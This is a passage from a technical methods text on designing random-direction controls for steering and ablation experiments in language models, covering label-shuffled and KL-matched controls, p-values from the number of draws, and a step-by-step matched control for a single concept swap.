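$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair i, u is the original direction at length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the invented example A is 3/5. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the spread of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. The models all came from two related Qwen series, so other models may differ.

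The label-shuffled directions' retained alignment with the original direction changed the outcome of the test. The original shifted the models' choice score by 4.23. None of the 320 isotropic directions shifted it as much, and neither did any of the 320 drawn from the top eight principal components. Four label-shuffled directions shifted it more, but their cosines with the original were between 0.80 and 0.93, so they closely resembled the direction under test. After correction for three comparisons, the original passed at the 1% level against the first two families and failed against the third, with a p-value of 0.016.

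Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the shuffled control is invalid. If the labels made no difference, the original would be another draw, and the p-value would be correct. But a direction's failure to beat near-copies of itself is weak evidence against it. They recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value, which needs no further runs of the model.

One possible fix is to make exactly half of the signs positive. The shared parts would then cancel completely in the invented example, but some alignment would remain in real data because the pairs contain different amounts of the shared direction. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues balanced the signs within blocks of 16 pairs, and a direction for continuing English text in French beat all three families in two models.

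Their measurements also show that isotropic directions can be easy to beat. They pooled all 960 control directions and grouped them by cosine similarity with the original.

| Average cosine with the original direction | Average shift | Share of the original's shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
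| 1.00 (the original) | 4.23 | 100% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 shares only 9% of its squared length with the original, yet such directions had almost three quarters of the effect. Many different directions would therefore beat the isotropic control, so beating it doesn't show that a direction is the right one. The groups mix three families that also differ in other ways, and all the data come from one behaviour at one layer. In the row at zero, directions unrelated to the original moved the score the desired way by more than a quarter as much as the original did, so a study without any control would have attributed the effect of some general disturbance to the concept.

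### Matching the disruption of other outputs

Two edits of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. To account for this, a researcher can measure the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the concept edit on prompts unrelated to the concept. The researcher then lengthens or shortens each random edit until it produces the same KL divergence on those prompts. This procedure only sets the length of an edit, so it works with any family of directions.

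For a small edit of length c along a unit direction v, the off-target KL is roughly

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 0.04 for the concept direction and 0.01 for a random one, edits of length 2 give a κ of 0.08 and 0.02. The random edit needs a length of 4 to be equally disruptive. A control matched only on length would have been too gentle here.

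The control has to be matched to the swap on prompts the swap isn't meant to affect. On the spider prompt, a successful swap changes the output a great deal, so a control matched to that change would be equally disruptive by construction.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared this control with two others. Raj tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. Raj built a direction for each behaviour from pairs of examples and chose layers and strengths on separate data, which gave 109 pushes. On new questions, the pushes raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. For each push, Raj drew 20 random directions from each of the three controls. The last column counts the pushes that beat the 97.5th percentile of their 20 draws, meaning they beat all or nearly all of them.

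| Control | Average effect of the control | Pushes that beat the control |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled, equal length | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Isotropic, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

All three averages are close to zero, but they would be even if every random push had a strong effect, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and small pushes along them have opposite effects. The same is true of shuffled labels. The counts are more informative because they depend on the spread of the draws, and they show that equal length was the easiest of the three controls to beat. In Llama 3.1, only 17 of 32 pushes beat the label-shuffled directions, some of which may have been near-copies of the learned direction, as in Qwen3-14B.

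Matching on KL isn't always possible. Raj counted a match as successful if the off-target KL was within 10% of the target on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. Matching succeeded for more than 99% of the draws in three models but only 82% in Mistral. If the directions that fail to match are unusual, leaving them out changes the control.

A swap barely changes the activation on an unrelated prompt, because that activation contains little "spider" or "ant". The off-target KL is therefore close to zero, whatever effect a larger movement in the same direction would have. To measure that effect, the researcher can record the displacement the swap produces on the spider prompt and add the same vector to activations on the unrelated prompts.

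### Random controls in experiments with lens vectors

Gurnee and colleagues' stream-of-consciousness experiment needed control perturbations of the same size as the edit, because AI graders scored the model's language and a general disturbance could easily have lowered the score. But suppression removes some of the original content, while adding a random vector leaves it in place. The best control therefore removes equally strong content that the lens doesn't pick out.

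The Gemma experiments measured a more specific outcome, whether the model gave the new entity's answer. Zahedi and colleagues matched their random edits to the J-lens swap in length, and almost none produced that answer. Random pushes of full length at the last token also produced the chosen word in at most 4% of cases at any layer. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the J-lens swap's effect. The random edits didn't share the geometry of the activations and had no link to a country, so they can't show that the effect depended on "Japan" specifically. The evidence for that is that the model said "Tokyo" and not the capital of some other country.

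In the third case, an ablation, the controls were less well matched. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They gave it prompts containing a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". In 25 cases the model answered as if the falsehood were true, although the J-lens readout contained the true answer. They ablated the lens vector for the false word at every token, in layers 19 to 29 of 32, and generated new answers.

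| Ablated direction | Corrected answers | Answers that changed at all |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| True word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Two people judged the first two rows without knowing which edit they were looking at. For the other two, Davide and Collovà searched automatically for the right word, and they regard the resulting count as an upper limit on the number of corrections. Three answers got worse after the false word was ablated.

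The difference between 11 and 0 is convincing evidence that not just any ablation would have worked. It is less clear whether the direction of the edit, rather than its size, made the difference. Davide and Collovà describe the random vector as having equal norm, but their procedure scales every direction to length 1 before the ablation, so the size of the edit depends on how much of that direction the activation contains. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for 1.6% of the length of h. The false word's direction probably accounts for more, since the prompt had just mentioned that word. The count of changed answers also suggests this.

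Davide and Collovà use the true-word row to answer this objection, since that ablation changed 12 answers and corrected none. But that ablation removes the word that a correction has to contain, so one would expect no corrections from it at any size. It also made the true answer disappear on 99 of 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. A random edit rescaled to match the displacement of the false-word ablation would be a better test, as would ablating another false answer of the same kind, such as "Madrid".

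The mismatch can also make a direction look useless. Davide and Collovà trained a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer. Ablating its direction in layers 19 to 29 changed only three answers and corrected none, so they conclude that the model doesn't use the direction to answer. But the probe's accuracy was only about 61% in those layers, and the edit may have been as small as one along a random direction. Ruling out the direction's use would require a larger edit at the probe's best layer.

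### How many draws

A random control has two sample sizes, the number of directions and the number of prompts. Testing more random directions gives a better estimate of how unusual the real direction is, while using more prompts measures each direction's effect more precisely.

For the first question, let K be the number of random directions and b the number whose effect is at least as large as that of the real edit. The p-value is

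$$p = \frac{1+b}{K+1}$$

The real edit counts as one of the K + 1 candidates, so p can't fall below 1/(K + 1) even if the edit beats every random direction. With Raj's 20 draws the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, so Raj treats the counts as descriptive. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 draws. Testing against three families takes more, because the usual correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws per family, but the lowest corrected p-value they could get was 3/101, or 0.030, so they increased the number to 320.

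Each random direction has to be tested on all the prompts and its results averaged into one value. Testing 20 directions on 25 prompts gives 500 results but only 20 averages, so the smallest possible p-value is still 0.048.

The number of prompts limits how much can be concluded from a random-direction control that corrects no answers. With no successes in n trials, the highest success rate still compatible with the data at the 95% level is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This is about 11% for the 25 prompts in the Minerva experiment and would be about 3% for 100 prompts. Ablating the false word corrected 44% of the answers, with a 95% interval from 27% to 63%, so even the low end of the interval is well above the control's 11% limit despite the small sample. If the ablation had corrected only 3 of 25 answers, or 12%, the control's zero successes would have been little evidence of a difference between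 the two.

### A matched control for one swap

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) shows how strict such a control can be. Shan took Qwen2.5-7B's activations when it had to name the number before 3 and subtracted its activations when it had to name the number after 3. Adding this difference to a prompt that asked for the letter after "i" should move the model's answer from "j" towards "h". The controls for each edit were 32 random vectors of exactly the same length, a difference taken from another operation, and four edits that should change nothing. One of the 36 planned combinations of prompt wording, domains and operations passed on both the first dataset and a separate one.

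The same approach works for swapping "spider" and "ant" at one token. Suppose h has 2,560 entries and a norm of 100, its inner products with the unit lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are 7 and 2, and the cosine between the two lens vectors is 0.2.

1. Choose the layer and the strength of the swap on other prompts. Decide in advance what to measure, for example the change in the margin of "6" over "8" and whether "6" becomes the top answer.
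2. Run the swap and record the displacement. At α = 1 its length is 5 × √(2/0.8), or 7.9. A typical random swap would move h by only 4, so an unscaled control would be about half as long.
3. Run edits that should do nothing, such as replacing h with itself. If the output changes, there is an error in the code.
4. Draw 199 isotropic directions, scale each to 7.9 and add it to h. Use the same 199 directions on every prompt in the test, but set the length for each prompt to that of the real swap there.
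5. Repeat this with 199 covariance-matched directions. If the swap beats the isotropic directions but not these, its effect may come from moving h along a direction in which activations vary a lot.
6. Add the real and the random displacements to activations on unrelated prompts and compare the off-target KL. If the random ones are less disruptive, run a second version with their lengths increased until the KL matches.
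7. Swap "spider" for other animals, with the displacement again scaled to 7.9, and check that each gives its own number of legs.
8. For each random family, count the directions that raise the margin of "6" over "8" by at least as much as the swap does on average over the prompts. If 2 of 199 do, p is 3/200, or 0.015. Report the lengths and the cosines with the real displacement along with it, so that readers can see how well the control matched.
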